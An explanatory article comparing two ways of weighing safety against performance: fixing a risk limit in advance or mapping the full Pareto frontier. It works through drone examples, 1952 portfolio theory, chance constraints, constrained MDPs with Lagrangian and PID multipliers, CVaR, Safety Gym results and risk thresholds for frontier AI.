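# Fixed risk limits or the whole trade-off curve: two ways to weigh safety against performance

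## The choice between a limit and a curve

Safety and performance trade off when a designer can make a system safer only by making it less useful. A train that runs more slowly derails less often but carries fewer passengers. An AI model that refuses more requests does less harm but helps less. A designer can handle this trade-off in two main ways. One is to fix the acceptable level of risk in advance and then get as much performance as possible within it. The other is to work out the whole range of best available trade-offs first, see how much performance is lost with each increase in safety, and then choose.

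Economists, control engineers and AI researchers use both fixed limits and trade-off curves, sometimes in the same project. The two methods can lead to different decisions from the same facts, as a small invented example shows.

### A drone with four settings

A company operates a delivery drone with four flight settings. The faster settings complete more deliveries and crash more often.

| Setting | Deliveries a day | Daily chance of a crash | Change from the setting above |
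|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.1% | – |
| B | 60 | 0.5% | 20 more deliveries for 0.4 points of risk |
| C | 61 | 0.9% | 1 more delivery for 0.4 points of risk |
| D | 70 | 2% | 9 more deliveries for 1.1 points of risk |

Suppose the operator has to pick one setting and keep it. A risk limit (or risk threshold) is a stated level of risk that the system may not exceed, however much performance the operator gives up. With a limit of 1% a day, settings A, B and C qualify, and the operator flies C because it makes the most deliveries. With a limit of 0.4%, only A qualifies. With a limit of 0.05%, no setting qualifies, so the drone stays on the ground.

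An operator who works this way never needs the last column of the table. Someone who reads that column will probably hesitate over C. Going from A to B adds twenty deliveries a day and 0.4 percentage points of daily risk, while going from B to C adds one delivery a day and the same risk. Over 250 days, that added risk leads to one more crash on average. The first step therefore yields 5,000 deliveries for each additional crash, and the second yields 250.

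This doesn't prove that the 1% limit was a mistake. If a 1% chance of a crash is acceptable, then C is the better choice, because it makes 61 deliveries instead of 60. An operator who still dislikes C has learned that they also care about risk below the limit. A limit alone ignores differences in risk below 1% and rules out every option above it, and few people think about crashes that way.

The 0.4% limit may instead be too strict. It holds the operator to 40 deliveries, when a risk of 0.5% would allow 60. There may be a good reason for the limit, such as a school under the flight path. But an operator who chose 0.4% because it sounded cautious might well have chosen 0.5% after seeing the table.

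The alternative procedure relies on the concepts of dominance and the Pareto frontier. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Imagine a fifth setting with 55 deliveries a day and a 0.6% chance of a crash. Setting B dominates it because B has more deliveries and less risk, so anyone who cares only about these two things has no reason to fly the fifth setting. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of options that no other option dominates. Nobody can improve on these options in one objective without losing something in another. All four settings in the table are on the frontier, because none dominates any other. An option on the frontier can still be a poor trade-off, as C is. B doesn't dominate C because B has one delivery fewer.

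The frontier therefore removes the plainly bad options, but somebody still has to decide how much a crash matters compared with a delivery. One way is to set a penalty weight, a fixed number that converts risk into units of performance so that the operator can combine both in one score. If the operator counts a crash as equal to the loss of 1,000 deliveries, each setting's score is its daily deliveries minus 1,000 times its daily chance of a crash. That gives 39 for A, 55 for B, 52 for C and 50 for D, so B scores highest. A scores highest at 10,000 deliveries per crash, and D does at 500. The best setting changes from D to B at a weight of about 667 and from B to A at 5,000, and no weight makes C the best.

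A penalty weight can be used in either approach, so it is better seen as a tool than as a third approach. An operator who fixes one weight in advance commits to a rate of exchange between risk and performance without seeing the options, much as an operator who sets a limit commits to an amount of risk. An operator who tries many weights and records the best option for each traces out at least part of the frontier.

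### From four settings to a decision process

Real systems rarely come with four labelled settings. A drone makes a decision every few seconds, and each decision affects later ones. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines by five components.

The first ingredient is a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, such as "two kilometres from the depot, battery half full, gusty wind, one parcel aboard". The second is a set of actions, such as carrying on, slowing down or turning back. The third is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances don't depend on anything earlier, so if last hour's weather affects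 the next minute's risk, the modeller has to include it in the present state. The fourth is a reward, a number that the system collects at each step, for example 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 otherwise.

The last component is a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as one now. Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight and keeps the total finite when the process has no end.

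A policy is a rule for what the system does in each state. "Turn back whenever the battery is below 30% and the wind is gusty, otherwise carry on" is a policy. A policy can also be random, such as one that turns back in that state only half the time. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest value.

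The designer tracks safety with a second running total, adding a cost of, say, 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 at every other step. Each policy then has an expected reward and an expected cost, which make it a point on the same kind of plane as A, B, C and D. The table doesn't show that Kushwaha and colleagues discount costs by the same factor as rewards. A crash late in the flight therefore counts for less than an early one, which is not what most people mean by the risk of a crash.

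The main change is the number of options. Even a toy model with 1,000 states and three actions in each has 3 to the power of 1,000 deterministic policies, too many to list in a table and compare. The designer has to use a search algorithm and specify what it should find. One option is to set a limit, which algorithms often meet by raising or lowering a penalty on cost until the policy complies. Another is to request the whole frontier, which usually takes more computation because the algorithm has to find many good policies instead of one.

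### Two papers of 1952

Both ways of choosing go back at least to 1952, when the economists Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy separately published papers on how to divide money among risky investments, Markowitz in March and Roy in July.

In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) set out to replace the rule that an investor should simply maximise expected return. An investor who follows that rule puts everything into the security with the highest expected return, or is indifferent among several if they tie. The rule never favours spreading the money, but Markowitz thought spreading it was plainly sensible. So he added a second quantity, the variance of the return (its average squared distance from the mean), and treated it as undesirable.

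Much of the paper's importance comes from showing how variance changes when an investor combines securities. If two shares each have returns with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%, a portfolio split equally between them has a standard deviation of about 14% when their returns are uncorrelated and 20% when they are perfectly correlated. Markowitz's own example was that a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. How much risk a holding adds depends on what else is in the portfolio, so the investor has to compare whole portfolios.

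Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other portfolio with at least the same expected return has less variance, and none with at most the same variance has a greater expected return. The efficient portfolios form the Pareto frontier for these two objectives, which runs from the portfolio with the smallest variance to the one with the largest expected return. Along it, the investor gains return only by taking on variance. Markowitz deliberately left the choice of a point on the frontier to the investor. Once the investor knew which combinations were attainable, he wrote, the investor "could state which he desired", and the analyst could then look up the portfolio that delivered it. Varian (1993), in *A Portfolio of Nobel Laureates*, recounts that Markowitz saw that the mathematics could identify only a set of efficient portfolios, not a single best one.

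The procedure works only if the investor cares about expected return and variance, and somebody can supply reasonable estimates of the returns, variances and correlations. Markowitz suggested starting from statistics and letting experienced people adjust the figures. Reasonable estimates are hard to produce. A curve drawn from bad estimates looks just as smooth as one drawn from good ones, but an investor who picks a point on it will get a different combination of expected return and variance from the one shown.

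Roy arrived at the same equation for the variance of a portfolio and at a similar efficient set, according to Rubinstein (2006), in *A History of the Theory of Investments*. He then took the step that Markowitz had declined to take, and advised one particular portfolio. His principle was "safety first". The investor names a disaster level d, a return that it is very important not to fall below, and then chooses the portfolio with the highest value of

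(μ − d) / σ

where μ is the portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation. The ratio measures how many standard deviations lie between the expected result and disaster. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of ending below d depends on this ratio alone and falls as the ratio rises, so the portfolio with the highest ratio is also the one with the smallest chance of disaster.

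Suppose a cautious portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 8%, and a bold one has 10% and 16%. If an investor defines disaster as losing more than 10%, d is −10%. The ratios are then 2 and 1.25, the chances of disaster are about 2% and 11%, and Roy's rule gives the cautious portfolio. Now suppose the investor has a debt to pay and would be ruined by any return under 4%, so d is 4%. The ratios become 0.25 and 0.375, the chances of disaster become about 40% and 35%, and the rule gives the bold portfolio. The stricter definition of disaster has led to the riskier portfolio. This makes sense for an investor who needs 4%, but it could be an unwelcome surprise to one who raised d only to be safer.

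Roy's rule is not strictly a risk limit like the one in the drone example. Roy fixed what counts as a disaster and minimized its probability, while an operator with a risk limit fixes the acceptable probability and maximizes performance. If a crash is the disaster, Roy's rule would always choose setting A for the drone, however many deliveries the other settings made. The important similarity is that the decision-maker states a number beforehand, and that number determines the choice without anyone having to look at the curve.

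Rubinstein likewise notes that Markowitz left investors to choose a portfolio from the efficient set, while Roy recommended a single one from it. Markowitz won a Nobel Prize in 1990 for his work on portfolios, and Roy, who published only one paper on the subject, is much less well known. In a passage that Rubinstein quotes, Markowitz (1999), in *The Early History of Portfolio Theory*, wrote that people often called him the father of modern portfolio theory but that Roy could claim "an equal share of this honor".

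Variance penalises unexpectedly high returns as heavily as unexpectedly low ones. Rubinstein credits Roy as the first researcher writing in English to stress that investors see the two differently. Markowitz moved some way towards Roy's view of risk in his 1959 book, where he recommended replacing variance with semivariance, which concentrates on the losses. The choice of measure matters to both approaches, because a limit and a curve mislead in the same way if they use the wrong quantity.

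### Where the two approaches part

The choice between a limit and a curve seems to be more than a matter of taste, because it can change which policies are available. In the drone example, a 1% limit leads to C, but no penalty weight does. Whether this gap arises only because the drone has just four settings is a mathematical question.

Limits are harder to defend on grounds of consistency. An operator with a 1% limit accepts the step from B to C, which gains 250 deliveries for each extra crash, but refuses the step from C to D, which would gain about 820. In most other settings, someone who accepted the worse trade and refused the better one would look confused. Defenders of limits can reply that crashes should not be traded for deliveries at all. It is unclear whether that reply is sound, or whether every limit implies an exchange rate between crashes and deliveries that the person who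 set it has not worked out.

Setting a penalty can hide the choice of how much risk to accept. A programmer who sets the penalty for a crash at 1,000 gets setting B, and one who sets it at 500 gets D, which has four times the risk. Neither has written down a probability that a manager or a regulator could object to. With a fixed limit, outsiders can at least read what risk is allowed. The curve gives them more information, but it leaves the decision to whoever uses it. If that is the delivery company, it earns money from the deliveries while the people under the drone bear the risk.

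Finally, a limit has to hold once the system is flying, and that can be hard to check. Of two drones with true crash rates of 0.9% and 1.1% a day, only the first complies with a 1% limit. Over a thousand days of flying, they will crash about nine and eleven times respectively, and luck alone can easily move either count by three. If the company can't tell which drone complies, it can't easily say what the limit has ruled out.

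## Setting the limit first: chance constraints and constrained decision processes

Designers have to state a limit as a precise mathematical condition before they can optimise within it. "At most a 1% chance of a crash" is nearly precise, but the operator still has to say whether it applies to a flight, a day or a year. Limits on repair bills are harder to state because the bills vary in size as well as in likelihood. Designers mostly cap either the probability that something goes wrong or the average cost.

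### Capping a probability

In an ordinary planning problem a constraint holds without exception, so that spending never exceeds the budget. With uncertain costs this can be impossible, because no repair budget covers every conceivable run of accidents. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out a method for planning over time under this kind of uncertainty. A chance constraint lets the cost exceed the budget, provided that the probability of this stays at or below a stated level:

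P(C > b) ≤ α

Here C is the uncertain cost, b is the budget and α is the permitted probability, such as 0.01.

Standard optimisation software can't use this condition directly, because C is random. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) showed that under certain conditions a planner can replace the problem with one that contains no random elements. In the simplest case, the cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

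To derive it, subtract μ from the cost and divide by σ. The result is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cost stays within the budget whenever this variable is at most (b − μ)/σ. Now let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Tables give z as 1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The chance constraint holds exactly when (b − μ)/σ is at least z, which rearranges to

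μ + zσ ≤ b

So the mean cost plus a safety margin has to fit within the budget. Suppose a drone company expects a yearly repair bill of $80,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and has a budget of $100,000. At α = 5% that total is about $96,400 and the plan passes. At 1% it is about $103,300 and the plan fails. The company could then fly less or make its costs more predictable. A standard deviation of $8,500 would be low enough without changing the mean.

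The quantity (b − μ)/σ is Roy's safety-first ratio, with a ceiling on costs instead of a floor on returns. Roy maximised this ratio, but a chance constraint only requires it to be at least z, so the planner can maximise something else.

The formula depends heavily on the normal distribution, which accident costs rarely follow, because they are small in most years and enormous in a few. If the company knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality still gives a safe margin, but at 1% that margin is 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33. The company would need a budget of about $180,000 for the same plan.

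The risks allowed under separate limits also add up. A company that sets ten separate 1% limits, say one for each depot, may face a chance of up to 10% that at least one depot goes over its budget. To keep the overall chance to at most 1%, the company can set each limit at 0.1%, which guarantees this but is often stricter than necessary. It can also constrain all ten together, which is usually harder to compute.

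### Capping an average over many decisions

For systems that make one decision after another, the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. It adds a limit to the decision process described earlier. If J(π) is the expected discounted reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost, the task is to

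maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. This is an expected-cost constraint, so it restricts the average over many runs and says nothing directly about any single run. In one common case it does the work of a chance constraint. If a crash costs 1, ends the run and is the only cost, and the designer doesn't discount, then the expected cost equals the probability of a crash.

An invented example shows how to solve such a problem. At each step, a drone has an 80% chance of calm air and a 20% chance of gusts, regardless of earlier weather. Flying fast delivers three parcels per step but causes, on average, $1 of damage per step in calm air and $5 in gusts. Flying slowly delivers one parcel per step and causes no damage. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the operator limits expected discounted damage to $13.

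One method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are how often a policy takes each action in each state, rather than the policy itself. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the drone takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The total reward is then the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a) over all states and actions, and the total cost is the sum of c(s, a) · x(s, a), where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step. Both are weighted sums of the x values, as linear programming requires.

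The x values also have to describe something that could happen. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the chance of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the chance of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, and the second sum runs over all s′ and a′. In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. A solver finds the non-negative x values that give the most reward within the cost limit. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for its state then gives the probability with which the policy takes action a there.

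In the drone example, the discounted steps add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, of which 8 are in calm air and 2 in gusts whatever the drone does. Flying fast delivers two more parcels per step in either weather but causes less damage in calm air, so the operator should spend the damage allowance there first. Eight fast steps in calm air use $8, and the remaining $5 covers one fast step in gusts. The best policy therefore always flies fast in calm air and flies fast in gusts half the time, chosen at random, for an expected 28 parcels and exactly $13 of damage. Always flying fast would deliver 30 parcels and cost $18, while flying fast in calm air and always slowing down in gusts would deliver 26 and cost $8.

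Altman proved that an optimal policy for a constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions may need randomness like this coin toss. Choosing at random between a fixed rule that exceeds the limit and one that stays below it lets the policy meet the limit exactly.

Linear programming makes the toy model with 1,000 states and three actions manageable because it solves for 3,000 unknowns instead of comparing 3^1,000 deterministic policies. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply every x by 1 − γ so that the values add up to 1. The limit must then be multiplied by the same factor, but this step is missing from their formula. With γ = 0.9, leaving it out would make the limit ten times too loose.

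### A penalty that adjusts itself

Linear programming requires the transition probabilities and a manageable list of states. A robot that learns from camera images has neither, so most researchers in safe reinforcement learning turn to the Lagrangian method. It combines reward and cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during optimisation until the policy meets the limit. While λ stays fixed, the problem is an ordinary decision process in which each step earns r − λc, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

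λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops under zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the drone example, the multiplier settles around 0.4 parcels per dollar. At that value, a fast step in gusts is worth 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, the same as a slow step. Below 0.4, the best response is to fly fast all the time, which causes $18 of damage, so the multiplier rises. A little above 0.4, it is best to slow down in gusts, which reduces damage to $8, so the multiplier falls.

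With a step size of 0.02 and a starting value of 0.05, the multiplier rises through 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 to 0.45, then alternates between 0.35 and 0.45 indefinitely. The first four policies break the limit, and after that every second policy does. The long-run average is exactly $13, but anyone under the drone during an $18 policy is exposed to the higher risk.

### Why training breaks the limit on the way

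Neural networks make the problem worse because each round of training changes the policy only a little. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained the problem by treating training as a feedback control system, like a heated room with a thermostat.

Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and a robot learns to reach its goal by cutting through dangerous areas. When its cost passes the limit, the multiplier starts to rise, but the penalty is still too small to change the robot's behaviour, so the cost rises further. Eventually the penalty is large enough to bring the cost down, but the multiplier keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit. The multiplier therefore peaks just when no further correction is needed. The robot then becomes much too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cycle starts again.

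These swings occur because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and when badly tuned it makes the multiplier swing a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Slowing the multiplier down doesn't help. The proofs that the method eventually reaches the best permitted policy rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that this may allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

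Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It sets the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where Δ is the present excess of cost over the limit, I is the running total of excesses (which never goes below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The developer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the old one again.

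The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as a violation occurs and lowers it as soon as the violation shrinks, which damps oscillations. The derivative term can act before any violation. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 15 to 22, and the running total is zero. Integral control alone sets no penalty, because the cost is still below the limit. With K_P = 0.25 and K_D = 1, the new rule sets a penalty of 0.25 × (−3) + 7 = 6.25. The integral term is still needed, because without it the cost could settle slightly above the limit.

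Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, simulated arenas in which robots pursue a task among hazards. With the old update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the arenas. Adding proportional control damped the swings across a wide range of K_I values while keeping rewards high, and adding derivative control removed remaining overshoot. A very large K_I also stopped the swings in cost, but only by making the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. Developers tuning the controller therefore need to watch the reward as well as the cost.

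Later tests are less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between the PID rule and the plain multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compared several multiplier rules using four learning algorithms on two driving tasks. Violation rates during training were 55% to 81% with the plain multiplier and 45% to 73% with PID. Their own rule, which also estimates disturbances that affect the cost and gradually tightens the limit, lowered the range to 29% to 71%, which is still far from never breaking the limit.

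Other methods restrict each change to the policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method. It requires a starting policy that already meets the limit, and uses it to calculate how much extra cost to allow in each state. It then adjusts every update, or every action, to stay within those allowances. In theory every policy along the way is safe, but the guarantee is only approximate in practice because the algorithm has to estimate future costs.

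The danger depends on where training takes place. A simulated robot can break the limit thousands of times without hurting anyone, so only the finished policy has to meet it. A robot that learns among people has to stay within the limit throughout training, and the plain Lagrangian method doesn't ensure that.

### What a limit on the average leaves out

A policy that meets its limit can still be dangerous if the limit applies to the wrong quantity. An example is three policies under an average limit of 25 per run.

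| Cost of a run | Average cost | Chance of exceeding 25 | Average over the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 30 in half of runs, otherwise 0 | 15 | 50% | 30 |
| 2,500 in one run out of 100, otherwise 0 | 25 | 1% | 2,500 |

All three policies meet the average limit. A chance constraint that allows a cost above 25 in at most 1% of runs excludes the policy that often costs 30 but permits the one that occasionally costs 2,500. It would still permit that policy if the rare cost were 2.5 million, because it limits only how often the cost exceeds the budget, not by how much.

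The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a stated percentage of outcomes, counting from the worst. A limit of 100 on this measure would exclude the rare-disaster policy and allow the other two. For normally distributed costs, the choice of measure makes little difference, since the CVaR at 1% is the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations and the chance constraint uses the mean plus 2.33. The measures differ more when a small share of outcomes is far worse than the rest, as is common with accidents.

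Experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. In one test, *Saute RL* uses a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards. Switching from the plain multiplier to PID lowered the average safety cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83, so the average alone would make PID look safer. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state so that the car can take it into account. Its average safety cost was 0.2 and its 99th percentile was zero, with only slightly lower performance on the task.

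A CVaR limit needs more data, because a designer who averages over the worst 1% of 1,000 runs uses only ten of them.

### When more safety stops mattering

These methods are useful only if a limit is the right way to express a safety requirement. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who built Safety Gym at OpenAI, argued that it is in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They held that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, where the system satisfies the requirement and reducing measured risk further no longer makes it usefully safer. The limit marks that point. Methods that treat safety as another objective to improve have no standard way to specify it, and may keep giving up performance for unnecessary safety.

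The argument works well for many physical quantities. A motor that can withstand a certain torque is not usefully safer at half that torque, and a robot arm two metres from a person is little safer at three. A designer who kept trading speed for distance beyond that point would slow the robot with little gain in safety.

It works much less well for probabilities of harm, such as the delivery drone's chance of a crash, where differences below the limit still matter. Ray and colleagues seem to accept this when they compare robots. If two robots both meet the limit and earn the same reward, the one with the lower cost over all of training ranks higher. They count all costs, including those below the limit, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. That is a sensible way to score robots, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety beyond the limit has no value.

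The saturation argument therefore supports limits where the designer can point to a physical or practical threshold. Elsewhere, a limit needs a different defence.

### Limits in units that people understand

A better general argument is that people can understand a limit before they see any results. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Someone who knows what counts as an unsafe step can judge whether 25 is too many and check afterwards whether the robot stayed within the limit. Engineers in other fields have long worked this way. Aviation, for example, has numerical limits on catastrophic failures.

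A penalty weight is harder to interpret than a limit. Ray and colleagues note that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing useful. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Stooke and colleagues observe that multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best policy under a given limit unchanged but makes the correct penalty weight ten times larger. The limit stays at 25 unsafe steps, which also makes it easier for outsiders to hold the designer to a limit than to a penalty.

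Ray and colleagues also suggest that safety requirements may carry over from one task to another. "Don't hit people" applies to a robot that assembles furniture and to one that packs boxes, although their rewards have little in common. Their experiments did not test this conjecture.

Critics reply that somebody still has to define the cost, and that a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. If the designer forgets to count a certain kind of collision, the robot can meet its limit and still hurt people. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints don't remove this problem, but they argue that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They add that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do may make the learning easier. This is a reasonable answer, but the usefulness of a limit still depends on how well the cost is defined.

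A limit that people understand can still greatly reduce performance. Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym arenas with hazards, two Lagrangian methods cut violations of the limit to about 2% or 3% of those of an ordinary robot that ignored hazards, but earned only 24% and 33% of its reward. Four-legged robots, which also had to learn to walk, earned almost nothing. Another method, constrained policy optimization, kept 78% of the reward but 59% of the violations. The losses partly reflect weak algorithms, so a better one might meet the same limit while giving up much less reward. Still, someone who simply set the limit at 25 could not have known in advance how much reward would be lost.

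### Deciding before the results come in

Organisations have another reason to fix limits early, because they may not trust themselves to judge fairly later. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make this case for companies that develop the most capable AI models. One such threshold might be that a new model may not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

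Suppose a company has spent a year and a lot of money on a model, then receives an estimate that releasing it carries a 2% risk of serious harm. If the company has no prior limit, it has a strong incentive to conclude that 2% is acceptable. If it set a limit of 1% a year earlier, it has to add safeguards, hold the model back or openly change the limit. Koessler and colleagues call the first response motivated reasoning and consider preventing it one of the main benefits of thresholds. A related benefit is that the company has to act on the estimate. Without a threshold, it can commission a careful risk assessment and then carry on as planned.

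Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the same incentive now applies to the estimate. A company that can't argue that a 2% risk is acceptable may argue that the true risk is 0.9%. Because there is little data on past incidents, the estimate depends on models and expert judgement, which makes it easier to reach a figure that suits the company. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and divide the question among them. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps an attacker come up with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on, so that no single person controls the final figure.

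Arguing about how large a risk is, rather than whether it is acceptable, still seems like progress. Outsiders can partly test an estimate against evidence, while a company can define "acceptable" however it wants. But this works only if someone outside the company sees the estimate and has the expertise to challenge it.

Thresholds also have advantages over rules about particular technologies. They apply directly to harm, so a company needn't restrict a harmless model just because it is large. They can put different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting a greater one, though Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates could achieve this without a threshold. Thresholds also leave a company free to find the cheapest safeguard that works, which matters because this year's best safeguard may soon be obsolete.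 But regulators have to examine each company's estimates, which takes far more expertise than checking whether the company has installed a required safeguard.

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. The worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and some may be of a kind nobody has thought of. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Another objection is that makers of general-purpose AI, like suppliers of electricity, can't foresee every use and shouldn't answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, as courts already do when they decide who is liable for an injury.

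Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because it requires judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather have no threshold at all, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

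Despite the benefits they list, they think that until risk estimates become reliable, thresholds should inform major decisions without determining them. They mainly propose using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first set its risk threshold, then work out which abilities in a model would take the risk above it, and use those abilities as capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards and are easier to test for. It could also compare risk estimates with the risk threshold directly, but exceeding it might lead only to a report to the board or the regulator, or to further tests.

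They even accept that a company might keep a capability threshold after learning that it lets through too much risk, because the abilities in question bring substantial benefits. This flexibility is understandable given how poor the estimates are. But a company that uses it is weighing risk against benefit after seeing the results, and the limit no longer protects it from its own motivated reasoning.

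## Showing the whole frontier first: multi-objective methods

Some decision researchers think people should weigh risk against benefit after seeing the options, and that it is a mistake to fix a limit beforehand. The classic statement of this view is *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that became a book in 1981. They argued that people never accept a risk by itself. People accept an option with its benefits, costs and risk, and their choice depends on the alternatives. They therefore concluded that "no single all-purpose number" expresses acceptable risk for a society.

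In the example of the drone with four settings, suppose the operator can only fly setting C or leave the drone on the ground. A 0.9% daily chance of a crash may then seem acceptable for 61 deliveries. Once an engineer adds setting B, which makes 60 deliveries at 0.5%, the same 0.9% looks careless because C makes only one more delivery. An operator with a 1% limit would fly C in both cases.

### Why one level doesn't fit everything

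Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, described two drivers, neither of whom has a fixed level of acceptable risk. One overtakes a slow car, taking on extra risk to save time. The other waits until well after the bars close before driving home, avoiding a risk because waiting is little trouble.

Fischhoff understood why regulators want a fixed limit. It gives engineers a clear target, and it lets an agency settle the ethical questions once and leave the checking to technical staff. But when the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed existing standards, it found no level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Acceptability also depended on whether the harm was reversible, whether people had chosen the exposure and what they gained from it. A one-in-a-million limit on the risk to someone living at a factory's boundary ignores these differences, because it applies equally to a worker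 who moved there for cheap housing and a short commute and to a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave.

This is a strong argument against one risk level for every technology. It is weaker against a limit that someone sets for one type of drone after studying what such drones can do, because that person has already considered the alternatives. Fischhoff himself proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. A curve of total deliveries against total crashes can't show this, because the customers and the people under the flight path may be different people.

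### Preferences that form only when people see the options

Reinforcement learning normally needs a single reward, so a designer with two objectives has to choose weights for them before training. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes situations in which this works badly. For example, a public transport system should keep both journey times and pollution low. If the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes every day, computing a new plan each morning may take too long. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of plans that includes the best one for any price, then look up the right one each day.

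In what Roijers and colleagues call the decision support scenario, nobody ever learns the right weights. A new train line might make the system more efficient but block a beautiful view, and the planner may be unable to say how much efficiency the view is worth. A committee whose members disagree would find it even harder. Roijers and colleagues concede that the planner could estimate the view's value from house prices, but they object that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Decision analysts therefore usually present the alternatives before asking about preferences.

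The clearest case may be medical treatment for a serious illness, an example in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019). Few patients could say in the abstract how many months of life they would give up to avoid severe side effects, but many could choose between two treatments after a doctor has described them.

Roijers and colleagues make this argument about weights. It applies less strongly to limits, which are easier to judge in advance, although the designer still has to guess how much a limit will reduce performance. They also accept that when the weights are known and simply multiply each objective, an ordinary algorithm can find the best policy, so nobody needs the whole set.

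### Sweeping weights and sweeping limits

The simplest way to compute a frontier is to solve the same problem many times with different settings. The drone that flies through calm air and gusts has four policies that always take the same action in the same weather:

| Policy | Expected parcels | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 10 | $0 |
| Fast in calm air only | 26 | $8 |
| Fast in gusts only | 14 | $10 |
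| Always fast | 30 | $18 |

Flying fast only in gusts is worse on both counts than flying fast only in calm air, so it drops out.

A designer can sweep the penalty weight, for example from 0 to 3 parcels per dollar of damage in steps of 0.1, and find the best policy for each weight. Below 0.4, the best policy is always to fly fast. From 0.4 to 2, it is to fly fast only in calm air, and above 2, it is always to fly slowly. The 31 optimisations therefore yield only three different policies, the corners of the frontier, and none of the random mixtures between them.

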